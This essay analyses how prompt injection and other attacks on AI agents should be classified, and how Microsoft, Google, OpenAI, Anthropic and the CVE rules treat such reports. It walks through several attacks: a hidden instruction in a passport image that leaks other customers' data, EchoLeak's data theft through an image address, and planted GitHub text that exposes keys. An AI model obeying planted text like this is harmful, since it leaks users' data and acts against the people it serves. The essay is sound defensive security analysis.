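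An outside check can also confirm that an action is allowed without confirming that anybody wanted it. Suppose a user may write to two clients, and a misleading document leads the agent to send one client's figures to the other. The mail software would allow the message because the user has permission to write to both. To prevent the error as surely as Hardy's repair would, the user would have to choose the recipient and the file and give the agent permission to use only those, just as Tymshare's customer would give the compiler a capability for one output file. This would make the agent safer, but the user would be doing much of its work. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems where the risk remaining after such measures is unacceptable.

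## Whether a separate class of vulnerability is needed

Engineers already have names for planted instructions, confused deputies and missing authorization checks. A new name is worth learning if it identifies a root cause that none of these cover, helps engineers detect attacks they would otherwise miss, or leads them to a fix they wouldn't think of under an old name. An attack doesn't need a new name just because it is serious or targets a new kind of software.

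Memory errors show how a narrower name can help. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold and overwrites whatever comes next. In a stack overflow, that includes the address of the instruction the program will return to, so an attacker who changes that address can redirect the program. Once engineers had singled out stack overflows, they could put a known value, called a canary, in front of the address and make the program stop if the value had changed. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) argues from this example that AI security needs finer categories too.

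A stack overflow is still a buffer overflow, so the example only sets the standard for a subclass, which is having a useful defence of its own. A separate class should also have its own root cause.

### Return-to-tool

The security company Trend Micro proposed the term "return-to-tool" in 2026. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park uses it for attacks in which planted text gets an agent to use its approved tools against the person or organization it serves. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who cannot run their own code strings together fragments of code already in the program. In a return-to-tool attack, the agent's tools take the place of those fragments, and the planted text determines how the agent combines them.

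Park calls return-to-tool both "a specific subclass of indirect prompt injection" and "a new class of attack". "Subclass" fits his definition better, because every return-to-tool attack begins with an indirect injection. He uses "return-to-tool" for what the attacker does with the agent's tools after the injection has delivered the text to the model.

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a replica its researchers built of the passport checks that banks run on new customers. A customer uploads a picture of a passport, and ordinary software converts it to text. An agent then extracts the name, date of birth and other details, saves them in a database and shows them to the customer for confirmation. The researchers hid an instruction in the picture, worded like a routine processing note, to add other customers' passport details to one of the fields. The agent looked up those records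 and copied them into the attacker's entry, so the confirmation page showed them to the attacker.

The researchers generated 200 versions of the hidden text and tried each on 13 models. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some data in response to at least one version. The weakness was therefore widespread among the vendors, but this result doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds, because a model that failed once in 200 attempts counts the same as one that failed every time.

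TrendAI's researchers trace the leak to "the privilege gap between the end user and the AI agent" rather than to the injection. The customer could see only one record, while the agent could read and change the whole database. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, and the fix is also familiar. If the agent can reach only the current customer's record, hidden text can't make it leak the others. Park objects that role-based permissions control access to tables, not to the rows inside them. But some databases, including Postgres, also let administrators restrict access to individual rows. A developer could also give the agent a narrow function that saves one passport instead of general access to the database.

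The TrendAI article opens with the claim that the agent "did exactly what it was designed to do". Each action was within the agent's permissions, but the operator had told it to extract the details of one passport, not to collect other people's. A model that perfectly obeyed the operator would have treated the hidden text as part of the document, and the attack would have failed. By Meta's account, the Instagram attack would have succeeded even against such a model. The Instagram attackers also planted nothing for the assistant to read, so return-to-tool doesn't cover what they did.

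The name may still help with detection. Park points out that the logs of such an attack show only an agent using its own account for permitted operations. Someone who knows the pattern can look for permitted operations that the current task doesn't require, such as reading several customers' records while processing one passport. That would be a useful defence for a subclass, although it would also flag an agent that made the same mistake without an attacker.

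### Scope violation

Ravia's own proposal is the "LLM scope violation". His team at the security company Aim coined the term for EchoLeak, a flaw it found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat messages, and outsiders have no access to it. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The message contained instructions worded for a human reader and did not mention AI, so Microsoft's injection filter let it through.
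2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the email, the model chose the most sensitive information it could see and wrote it into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image. Microsoft blocked images from unknown sites, but this address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service, which forwarded the request, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

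The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, according to Ravia.

By Ravia's definition, a scope violation occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares the model to a "suid" program on a Unix computer, which runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. Someone outside the company cannot open its internal documents, but the model can open them when it follows instructions in that person's email. This makes the model a confused deputy, and Ravia himself writes that indirect prompt injection is the best existing classification. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the flaw, also calls it a prompt injection exploit in its subtitle and attributes the term "scope violation" to Aim.

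The label is more useful as the name of a subclass. A filter can hardly recognise an instruction that looks like normal office correspondence, but software might detect that text from outside the company is about to influence an answer containing internal data. One mitigation in the case study, "prompt scope isolation", is based on a similar idea. If it works, it could help protect against scope violations as canaries did against stack overflows. However, Ravia gives no test results for such a defence, and Aim had a commercial interest in the idea because it sold one.

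The definition also depends heavily on consent, which users rarely spell out. Suppose a customer asks by email when an order will arrive, and an employee tells Copilot to draft a reply. The customer's email causes the model to consult the company's internal delivery schedule. The employee wants this but never explicitly agreed to it. A defence that blocked every such combination of outside email and internal data would make Copilot much less useful.

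The Instagram attackers asked the system directly to perform an action, rather than trying to extract trusted data from the model's context.

### Excessive agency and the list for agents

Unlike the other proposals, which describe what an attacker does, OWASP's "excessive agency" describes a flaw in the system. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model cause damage, whatever makes the model "malfunction". It lists three root causes: tools that the agent's job does not require (excessive functionality), tools with more access than they need (excessive permissions), and the power to take high-impact actions without an independent check (excessive autonomy).

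The word "malfunction" fits the Instagram case poorly, because Meta maintains that the assistant did not malfunction. OWASP's root causes fit better. An assistant for locked-out users has to be able to start a password reset, so its functionality was not obviously excessive. But it did not need to be able to send reset links to any address, and no effective check prevented a request from leading to an account takeover. OWASP also recommends the right fix, which is to enforce authorization in the systems that receive the agent's requests instead of leaving the decision to the model.

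None of this requires a new root cause. Giving a program only the access it needs has been standard advice since the 1970s. OWASP's excessive agency category still helps in deciding what to fix first. In the 2026 edition, it rose from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The new ranking draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in the announcement by OWASP (2026), said that expert opinion and the incident data match most clearly on excessive agency. OWASP also expanded the list's mappings to older catalogues, including MITRE's, so it evidently does not regard its categories as replacements for them.

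In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agents. Going by the summaries in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, several entries overlap with the names above. "Agent Goal Hijack" covers malicious content, such as a planted instruction, that changes an agent's objectives. "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" covers agents that misuse legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, which includes nearly everything Park calls return-to-tool. "Identity and Privilege Abuse" covers agents that unintentionally reuse, escalate or leak access they have inherited. It comes closest to the Instagram case, but there the assistant used its access for the wrong person.

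The full list, which the AI-testing company Giskard (2025) reproduces, mixes different kinds of category. "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" describes where an attack comes from, "Unexpected Code Execution" describes what the agent does, and "Cascading Failures" describes what happens afterwards. One incident could belong under all three. This overlap doesn't matter in a checklist, but it means the list can't be used to decide which class an attack belongs to.

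### Four properties of a secure action

A more systematic approach is to define what makes an agent's action secure and then classify attacks by which part of the definition they violate. Siu, He and colleagues proposed such a definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (March 2026). They argue that the same action can be legitimate or an attack depending on its context, which they write as `C = (p, Tr, M, E, S_auth, G)` (the subscripts that mark each step are omitted here).

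| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `p` | The user's prompt |
| `Tr` | The trajectory: the agent's actions so far and what it observed after each |
| `M` | The agent's memory, including the operator's standing instructions |
| `E` | The state of the outside systems on which the agent acts |
| `S_auth` | The sources of information that the system has authenticated |
| `G = (S, R)` | All sources `S` and the permissions `R` between them; `(s, s′) ∈ R` means that `s` may access or influence `s′` |

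To judge an action `a`, one also has to know what the user wants and whether the action serves it. The function `H_p` extracts the objective from the prompt, so `o₀ = H_p(p)`, and `O` is the set of objectives that the agent may pursue at all. `H_Tr` and `H_a` return 1 if the trajectory and the next action, respectively, serve the objective, and 0 if they do not. Two more functions identify which inputs acted as instructions and where each input came from. Siu and colleagues call these functions oracles because nobody can yet compute them reliably. An action is secure if it has all four of these properties:

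```
secure(a, C) if and only if

  task alignment:        o₀ ∈ O and H_Tr(Tr, o₀) = 1

  action alignment:      H_a(a, Tr, o₀) = 1

  source authorization:  for every source s of every instruction,
                         s ∈ S_auth or H_a(a, Tr, o₀) = 1

  data isolation:        for every source s and destination s′ of the data,
                         (s, s′) ∈ R
```

Task alignment means the user's objective is permitted and the agent is still pursuing it. Action alignment means the next step serves that objective. Source authorization means the agent follows instructions only if they come from an authenticated source or serve the user's purpose. The second condition covers cases such as a user asking the agent to follow a recipe from an unauthenticated website. Data isolation means information goes only where the permissions allow.

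The revised version of *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, July 2026) defines the properties in words and classifies some attacks differently.

| Attack | Condition in the March version | Property violated, March | Property violated, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | `o₀ ∉ O`: the user's objective is outside the permitted set | Task alignment | Task alignment |
| Direct injection | An authenticated user's objective is permitted in itself but conflicts with the operator's | Task alignment | Task alignment |
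| Indirect injection | An instruction comes from an unauthenticated source, and `H_a = 0` | Source authorization and action alignment | Source authorization, possibly followed by others |
| Confused deputy | An authenticated user has no permission for a resource, but the agent has it and uses it | Source authorization | No separate entry |
| Task drift | The agent changes its objective without approval | Task alignment | Task alignment |
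| Capability misuse | The objective is unchanged, but one action does not serve it | Action alignment | Action alignment |
| Leak between contexts | `(s, s′) ∉ R` for some flow of data | Data isolation | Data isolation |
| Malicious tool | A tool secretly does something else or returns false results | Task alignment | No separate entry |
| Memory poisoning | The agent stores false information and later relies on it | Mainly source authorization | Data isolation, then source authorization |

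These definitions separate jailbreaks from direct injections more clearly than most informal ones do. Helping with a biological weapon is outside `O` because the agent may not do it for anyone, so getting that help is a jailbreak. Explaining a company's pricing algorithm is inside `O` because an internal auditor might legitimately ask for it, but a customer's request may go against the operator's instructions, in which case it is a direct injection.

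The March formula, however, has a logical flaw that keeps its source authorization test from ever changing the result. The formula requires `H_a = 1` for action alignment and also accepts `H_a = 1` as one of two ways to satisfy source authorization, so any action that passes the first test also passes the second. In Siu and colleagues' own example, an agent is buying ingredients, and text on a recipe website specifies which of the user's payment methods to use. They call this a violation of source authorization, but their formula would accept it because the purchase serves the user's objective.

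The formula also checks only whether a source is authenticated. An employee who gets an agent to reveal everyone's salaries is authenticated but has no right to see them, so the confused deputy case passes the source test too. The July version corrects this by checking whether the source has the authority to issue the command. It also makes task alignment fail if the requester isn't entitled to authorize the objective.

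To show that an action's content isn't enough to identify an attack, one member of the team went through all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and a similar set of tests called WASP. For each task, the researcher constructed a situation in which a real user might ask for the same thing. In one WASP task, the attacker tries to get the agent to change a user's email address. A legitimate user might request the same change when "reclaiming an account", which is what Meta built its assistant to help with. The researcher invented all the scenarios alone, and some are more plausible than others, but one plausible scenario is enough to show that a filter could not safely block the action.

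To justify a new classification, the properties should also help engineers choose defences. Siu and colleagues cite AgentDojo results in which two defences that they match to action alignment cut attack success by 86% and 88%, while defences that dealt only with the source of instructions cut it by at most 28%. But one of the successful defences was an injection detector, a type of tool that the July version treats as a poor attempt at source authorization. If the same tool can count towards either property, the comparison is weak evidence of which property matters more. The detector also reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks from 69% to 41.5%.

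### The framework applied to three cases

The table applies both versions to the Instagram takeovers, to the planted email that tells the assistant Marvin to forward password resets, and to the forged courier email that leads a shop's agent to issue a refund.

| | Instagram | Planted instruction | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | March: holds. July: fails | Fails once the agent pursues the attacker's goal | Holds |
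| Action alignment | Holds | March: fails. July: can hold, because it measures the action against the agent's new goal | Holds, judged by what the agent has read |
| Source authorization | March: holds because of the "or". July: arguably fails | Fails | March: holds because of the "or". July: unclear |
| Data isolation | Depends on what counts as the destination | Fails when the emails go to the attacker | Holds |
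| Closest named attack | Confused deputy | Indirect injection | Malicious tool |

The Instagram attack falls between the framework's categories. It was not a jailbreak, because linking an email address to recover an account was a permitted objective. The attackers' real objective was theft, but `H_p` works only from the prompt, and the prompt did not mention theft. It was not a direct injection either, because that requires an authenticated user. The attackers were apparently logged out, and the March paper counts logged-out users as unauthenticated sources.

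The attack nearly fits the framework's definition of a confused deputy, because Meta's tool had permission to change the victim's account and the attacker did not. It falls outside the definition only because the definition requires an authenticated user. Siu and colleagues state that their framework assumes working authentication and access control and is less useful without them. Account recovery has to work without the usual authentication, so the case violates the framework's assumptions, which is a weaker finding than the discovery of a previously unknown kind of attack.

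Under the March formula, the takeover might even count as secure. The objective was permitted, the assistant's actions served it, and the source test passed automatically, so only data isolation could fail. In the version shown in the videos, it does fail, because the attacker's address went into the victim's account record, which the attacker had no permission to influence. In Meta's version, the assistant passed the address to a recovery service that anyone could use, and the back end sent the link. Data isolation then fails only if the link counts as information the agent sent.

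In either case, the attack violates one of the properties in the July version, because the requester had no authority over the account. But the July version has no name for the attack, because its definitions of jailbreak and direct injection still require an authenticated user and it has dropped the separate entry for confused deputies. MITRE's catalogue already has suitable names, such as weak password recovery.

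The false-facts case is a more serious problem for the framework. `H_Tr` and `H_a` depend on the objective and on what the agent has done and observed, not on the actual state of the world, `E`. A forged email and a genuine one with the same wording produce the same trajectory, so each function must return the same value for both. If it is right to issue a refund after the genuine email, a refund after the forgery also passes the framework's checks. Siu and colleagues write that false results from a malicious tool make `H_Tr` return 0, but this can happen only once something in the trajectory contradicts those results.

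Source authorization could fill this gap if agents had to authenticate facts as well as commands. In one example from the July paper, a log entry from a spoofed support address states that a user named Bob is a verified administrator who should receive more privileges, and an agent believes it. Siu and colleagues count this as a failure of source authorization, which suggests that the category could cover false facts. But the log entry also recommends an action, which the forged courier email need not do. An agent that ignored every fact from an unauthenticated source would also be of little use for handling email.

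In March, the researchers conceded that agents may need a way to distinguish instructions from information. They reviewed 87 papers and could match the documented attacks to their four properties, but they do not claim four are enough. The false-facts case is a good reason to consider a fifth property, which would require the facts behind a consequential action to come from a source the system can verify.

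### A new class, an old one or several labels

The argument for a separate class is that people who look for a malfunction will miss attacks that do not need one. An agent may pass all of its vendor's tests for planted instructions and forbidden requests and still make a payment in response to a forged email.

The main objection to a separate class is that "the agent worked as designed" rules out one cause without identifying another. The Instagram system needed a reliable check of the email address, while the refund agent needs access to the courier's records. These attacks have no detection method in common, and their repairs are alike only in that both check something. An engineer would learn very little about what to do from a class that contained both.

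A narrower class might survive this objection. It would cover attacks that use false evidence to deceive an agent that is following its instructions, and that would not work against a fixed web form. The operator's mistake is to let the agent act on claims that nothing else verifies. Even this has precedents, since forgers have long deceived clerks, and MITRE's catalogue has an entry for software that does not sufficiently verify the authenticity of data. But an agent relies on a much wider range of claims than ordinary software, and its operator cannot list them all in advance. That could justify a subclass once somebody develops a defence specific to it, but none of the proposals above includes one.

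The simpler view is that these attacks are old flaws in a new place. This fits the Instagram case very well, since its repair predates language models, and the passport test fairly well, since narrower permissions would have protected the other customers. But the place can change how dangerous a flaw is. Another TrendAI test used a database connector that was meant to be read-only but had a published flaw that allowed changes. The flaw seemed minor as long as only trusted staff could type queries. Once an agent with the connector began reading support tickets, any customer could exploit the flaw by submitting one. An engineer who filed it under its old class would have known the right repair but might have badly underestimated its urgency. Old repairs also don't fully stop planted instructions, because nobody can completely separate instructions from data inside a model.

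Both difficulties shrink if an attack can have several labels. Park already separates how an attack reaches the model from what the attacker does with the tools. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly sort attacks by the attacker's access, the system's autonomy and the extent of the harm. They arrange the attacks in five levels but concede that these are "partly orthogonal and may co-occur". Their table places EchoLeak, for example, among attacks that enter through tools. But the attacker only had to send an email, which would put EchoLeak one level lower, with other indirect injections.

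With separate labels for entry route, mechanism, weakness and harm, nobody has to choose a single level:

| Case | Entry route | Mechanism | Weakness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Support chat | False claim to own an account | Missing or faulty ownership check | Account takeover |
| Passport test | Uploaded picture | Planted instruction | Agent can read every customer's record | Data leak |
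| EchoLeak | Email | Planted instruction | Outside text can influence answers that contain internal data, and a permitted web address can carry data out | Data leak |
| Forged courier email | Email | False evidence | No comparison with the courier's records | Wrongful payment |

The labels also clear up some of the disagreement about Instagram. "Prompt injection" describes a mechanism, but probably the wrong one. "Social engineering" describes the mechanism as a false claim of ownership, while "authorization flaw" describes a weakness, so those two labels can both be correct.

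The main objection to using several labels is that they can make a case look better understood than it is. Outsiders can usually see the entry route and the harm, but the weakness is often hidden in code and instructions that the company has not published. In the Instagram case, the videos and Meta's letter conflict on what the weakness was. A scheme with enough labels can also accommodate any attack, so its users may never notice that a category is missing. People who have to record an incident under one heading will still ask which label comes first.

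Incidents should be classified first by the weakness exploited, because the weakness determines the repair. The Instagram takeovers therefore belong under weak password recovery, and the other labels describe how the attackers got in, which was by chatting with an AI agent. The evidence so far does not support a separate class for agents that serve an attacker while working as designed. The best candidate for a new subclass is an attack that uses false facts to deceive an agent that is following its instructions, but that would fail against a fixed web form.

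## When vendors and registries accept a report as a vulnerability

Researchers can give an attack several labels, but a company that receives a report of one has to decide whether the attack exploits a security vulnerability. That decision affects whether the finder gets paid, how urgently the company fixes the flaw and whether the product's other users hear about it.

### How a company handles a report

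Many companies run a *bug bounty programme*, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer versions of its Copilot assistant, pays between $100 and $30,000. A report goes through roughly these steps:

1. The researcher submits the report through Microsoft's portal, with instructions for repeating the attack and the ID of the conversation.
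2. Microsoft compares the report with its scope rules, which list the products it covers and the kinds of problem it usually won't pay for.
3. Staff check that the attack works on the latest version of the product.
4. They rate its severity as critical, important, moderate or low. Low-severity flaws earn nothing.
5. They set the payment according to the type of flaw, its severity and the completeness of the report.
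6. If the flaw is going to become public, somebody may assign it a CVE number, which is an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures register.

The label matters most at the scope check, where Microsoft removes reports it considers to be about "content" from the bounty process. It also affects the size of the award. A complete report of a critical authentication or access-control flaw earns $20,000, but one about "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, earns at most $8,000. Microsoft pays the highest award for which a report qualifies, so a researcher who has used an injection to exploit a missing access check could earn more by proving that the check is missing.

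Microsoft rates an injection's severity by what it does to other people. In a November 2024 version of its guide, since revised, Microsoft rated an injection "critical" if it let an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. It rated the injection "important" if the victim had to click on something. If the attacker could only influence what the model wrote, Microsoft treated it as a content issue.

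### Whether companies judge by technique or by effect

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme, announced in October 2025, excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. But according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's own examples of qualifying bugs include an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Both reports can be right if Google pays for the effect of an attack rather than for the injection itself. Its top category, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, is for attacks that "modify the state of the victim's account or data", whatever method the attacker uses.

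Google also used to have a category that came close to describing an agent that works as designed and still serves an attacker. A March 2025 version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an "abuse risk" as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. One example is a useful social network feature that lets people check which of their contacts have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use it to build a huge database. Google contrasted such risks with security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, whereas it often keeps a feature that poses an abuse risk and adds protection against large-scale misuse.

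The distinction evidently confused people, and Google admitted when it launched the new programme that the scope of its AI rewards "wasn't always clear". A single panel now pays the highest amount available for either abuse or security, so researchers no longer lose money when Google files a report under the less valuable heading.

OpenAI (2026) runs separate safety and security programmes but can move reports between them. Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, accepts serious problems "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". These include attacks in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent, and other harmful actions by an agent if the harm is plausible and material. Reports of users getting access beyond their permissions go to the older security programme. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* summarises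 the new scope as "design or implementation issues" that lead to material harm. This wording could cover an agent that did what its makers intended.

OpenAI accepts a report that planted text can take over an agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This saves its staff from investigating flukes, but the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker who can email thousands of people may be satisfied with a method that works on one in a hundred. Rehberger's malicious archive contained no planted instruction, so under OpenAI's rules it would probably count as one of the other harmful actions, which have no threshold. It would have met the 50% threshold anyway, since it fooled Anthropic's Claude Code 80% of the time.

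Anthropic decides which reports to accept according to where the flaw is. Its policy on the bounty platform HackerOne, published in May 2026, covers its "infrastructure and code" and excludes "model content and responses", including jailbreaks. Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address, and it also runs a model safety programme whose participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The HackerOne policy does not mention prompt injection by name. An injection that causes an agent to run a command involves both the model's response and the code that let the command run, so the policy could be read as covering or excluding it.

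| Company | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections | Unauthorized actions by agents | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Handles them as content issues | Accepts them if they affect someone other than the attacker | Accepts them if severe enough | Effect |
| Google | Excludes them | Excludes them as content issues, but pays for harm to a victim's account or data | Accepts them on the same basis | Effect |
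| OpenAI | Excludes them, apart from occasional private campaigns | Accepts takeovers of a victim's agent that work at least half the time | Accepts them if the harm is plausible and material | Effect |
| Anthropic | Excludes them and provides a separate channel | Has no explicit rule | Accepts flaws in its code, with an exception for one mode that users switch on | Location of the flaw |

Independent programmes make similar distinctions. 0DIN's *Program Scope* separates attacks that let someone read, write or execute something through an application from those that affect only the model's output, which it treats as jailbreaks. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, gives excessive agency its second-highest default priority, but its definition covers only agents with more power "than is intended". A company that deliberately gave its agent dangerous powers could therefore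 argue that the definition doesn't apply.

Most of these programmes could have classified the Instagram flaw without difficulty. A researcher who found the same fault in one of Google's flagship AI products could have reported it as an attack on a victim's account, and OpenAI would have sent the report to its security programme. Microsoft's categories for authentication and access control also fit. Anthropic's wording is less helpful because it excludes both "account takeovers" and "social engineering". Those exclusions are probably meant to stop researchers from attacking real people, since Anthropic elsewhere forbids attacks on other people's accounts, but read literally, either one would exclude the Instagram attack. In all four cases, a researcher would have done better to report that strangers could receive reset links than to report that they had persuaded a chatbot to help.

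Scope rules can also exclude a serious attack because of who built the agent. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how the security company's researchers built an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code tool for creating agents, then used a simple prompt injection to make it leak credit card data and book a trip for $0. Microsoft's Copilot bounty does not list Copilot Studio among its products, and it normally excludes flaws in applications that users create. Excluding such flaws is reasonable if the builder gave the agent too much power, but less so if the product made a dangerous setup easier than a safe one.

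### The CVE definition and an agent that behaves as documented

A company can decide which reports it will pay for, but the CVE register has common rules. CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software companies covering their own products, assign CVE numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a product has a vulnerability if an attacker can use at least one weakness in it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also describes conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

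Suppose a company sells a support agent and states in the manual that the agent will send a password-reset link to any address the customer gives. An attacker asks for a reset link for somebody else's account, receives it and gains access to private data. The agent behaved as documented, but it contains a weakness, weak password recovery. Even if the manual counts as the explicit security policy, the attack violates an implicit one, because account holders assume that strangers cannot reset their passwords.

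The company's best defence would be the rule that numbering authorities "may" decide a default setting is not a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known. But the programme only permits that decision, whereas it recommends that authorities "should" treat defaults that enable direct exploitation as vulnerabilities. The rule is also hard to apply to account recovery, since the victims may never have seen the documentation.

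If an agent is safe by default and an authorised user makes it less safe, the CVE rules advise against treating the change as a vulnerability, provided it is well documented. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that accepts the agent's edits automatically. The agent can then change any file in its working folder, and other software may run the changed files. Anthropic regards this as the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on. The CVE rules would support that position as long as the documentation makes the risk clear.

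But permission to act without asking does not excuse every flaw that becomes worse in that mode. In July 2026, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported on a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. The assistant starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's email. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high by default and critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking". Users who switched it on had agreed to let Claude act without confirmation on their own requests, but not on requests from another extension. As in the Instagram case, the product did not check who was making the request.

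Prompt injection is harder to fit into the CVE rules because many products rely on filters to catch it. Under these rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique, for example with a new wording that a filter misses, should not count as a vulnerability by itself unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. But if the agent then sends one customer's records to another, the product has let an attacker gain access, which is one of the rules' examples of a security impact.

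Another rule helps determine whether the flaw belongs to the model or to the product built on it. If a component can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely should get its own CVE number. Otherwise, the component gets a single number that covers all of those products. Since ordinary code can limit the damage from planted text, each inadequately restricted agent should arguably get its own number. Someone who thinks no restriction is adequate would instead assign one number to the model.

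The software's maker usually gets the first chance to assign a number, but it does not have a veto. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the flaw is not public and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher must use a dispute procedure. The rules forbid refusing a number solely because the product uses AI, and they advise authorities who cannot reach a clear decision to assign one. These decisions still depend largely on judgement, because the programme cannot list every implicit security policy that users expect a product to follow.

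### Three disputes

In January 2026, it became public that Microsoft had rejected four reports about Copilot. The engineer John Russell had got Copilot to reveal its *system prompt*, the standing instructions from its operator. He had also found ways to upload forbidden files by encoding them and to run commands in Copilot's sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated. According to the security blog HackingPassion, Microsoft closed the cases, writing that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". TecnetOne, a company that also blogged about the dispute, reports that Microsoft rejected the findings because they did not meet its official criteria.

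Those criteria explain the answer. Microsoft excludes attempts to extract the system prompt, and injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Neither blog reports that Russell reached another user's data. His findings may still help an attacker, since a system prompt can reveal which tools an assistant has and what it is supposed to refuse. Microsoft last revised its bounty page in October 2026, and the page still excludes leaks of the system prompt.

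Microsoft responded differently to Reprompt, another Copilot injection from the same month, which it patched, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. One click by the victim let the attacker's server send Copilot a series of questions about the victim's files, location and plans, and the questions continued even after the victim closed Copilot. Both cases used prompt injection, but Reprompt could be used against someone other than the attacker.

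The second dispute was about whether to warn the public. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, planted instructions in titles and comments on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub read the text and revealed secret keys and tokens. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, all three companies paid Guan, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first called the problem a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", and later paid $500.

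Anthropic raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4, near the top of the scale, and paid Guan $100 in November 2025. It also added to the security section of its documentation. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic pays $100 for reports that lead it to document a risk. The matching sum suggests that Anthropic was already treating such findings in 2025 as risks to warn users about rather than flaws to repair.

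Companies often judge a report by what they change in response. In a 2024 version of its security rules, OpenAI promised credit to the first person to report a flaw that led to a change in code or configuration. That works for ordinary bugs, but if a company decides that its agent behaved as intended, it has no code to change. A researcher who reports a way to steal keys may then get the same reward as someone who reports an unclear paragraph in the manual.

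The Next Web attributes the companies' silence to the lack of an established way to disclose agent flaws, which often have only a partial fix. But three flaws in another Anthropic product, a connector between agents and the code-tracking program Git, did receive CVE numbers. Under the CVE rules, authorities are also supposed to assign numbers whether or not a fix exists. Guan objects that without a number or an advisory, people using an older version may never learn that they are exposed, because security scanners have nothing to look for.

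The third dispute concerns what a user agrees to by starting an agent. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe their IBM team's 2025 tests of two commercial agent products. One was an assistant that helps programmers fix reported bugs. Almost anyone can write a bug report, and the project's owner starts the assistant by adding a tag to it. The testers hid instructions in a report so that the owner saw blank space in their place, while the assistant read the full text. The testers could then change the fixes it proposed and run their own commands on the company's servers.

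When the testers asked what protections existed, the developers answered that users who tag a report are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues replied that people cannot meaningfully approve instructions they cannot see. They could have added that the owner had no authority to consent to an attack on the company's servers.

The testers also found that an attack using false information could succeed even when there was no real bug. When an error message in the report did not match the project's code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. The assistant was presumably designed to read bug reports and rely on their descriptions of errors, but an attacker could use this to influence the repair.

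Eykholt and colleagues also set limits, however. The second product let customers build agents, and a customer could easily have built a malicious one. The testers left this out of scope because it would not have revealed a flaw in the platform. Instead, they looked for ways a customer could gain access to systems the platform was supposed to protect.

### How much the word "vulnerability" should cover

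Companies have good reasons not to count every unwanted output as a vulnerability. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) explains why Google excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who wrote it, so its harm to users is hard to assess. Deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same is also hard, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so the company may never fix them all. If each one counted as a vulnerability, engineers could no longer use the label to decide what to repair first.

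Even reports within the rules can be hard to check. Because a model's responses vary, Google's staff cannot always tell whether a report is wrong or describes something that happens once in a hundred attempts. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. Still, Brown and Jaycox write that Google's programme received more than 140 reports about generative AI in its first year and that about one in six led to a repair, about the same rate as for Google's other products.

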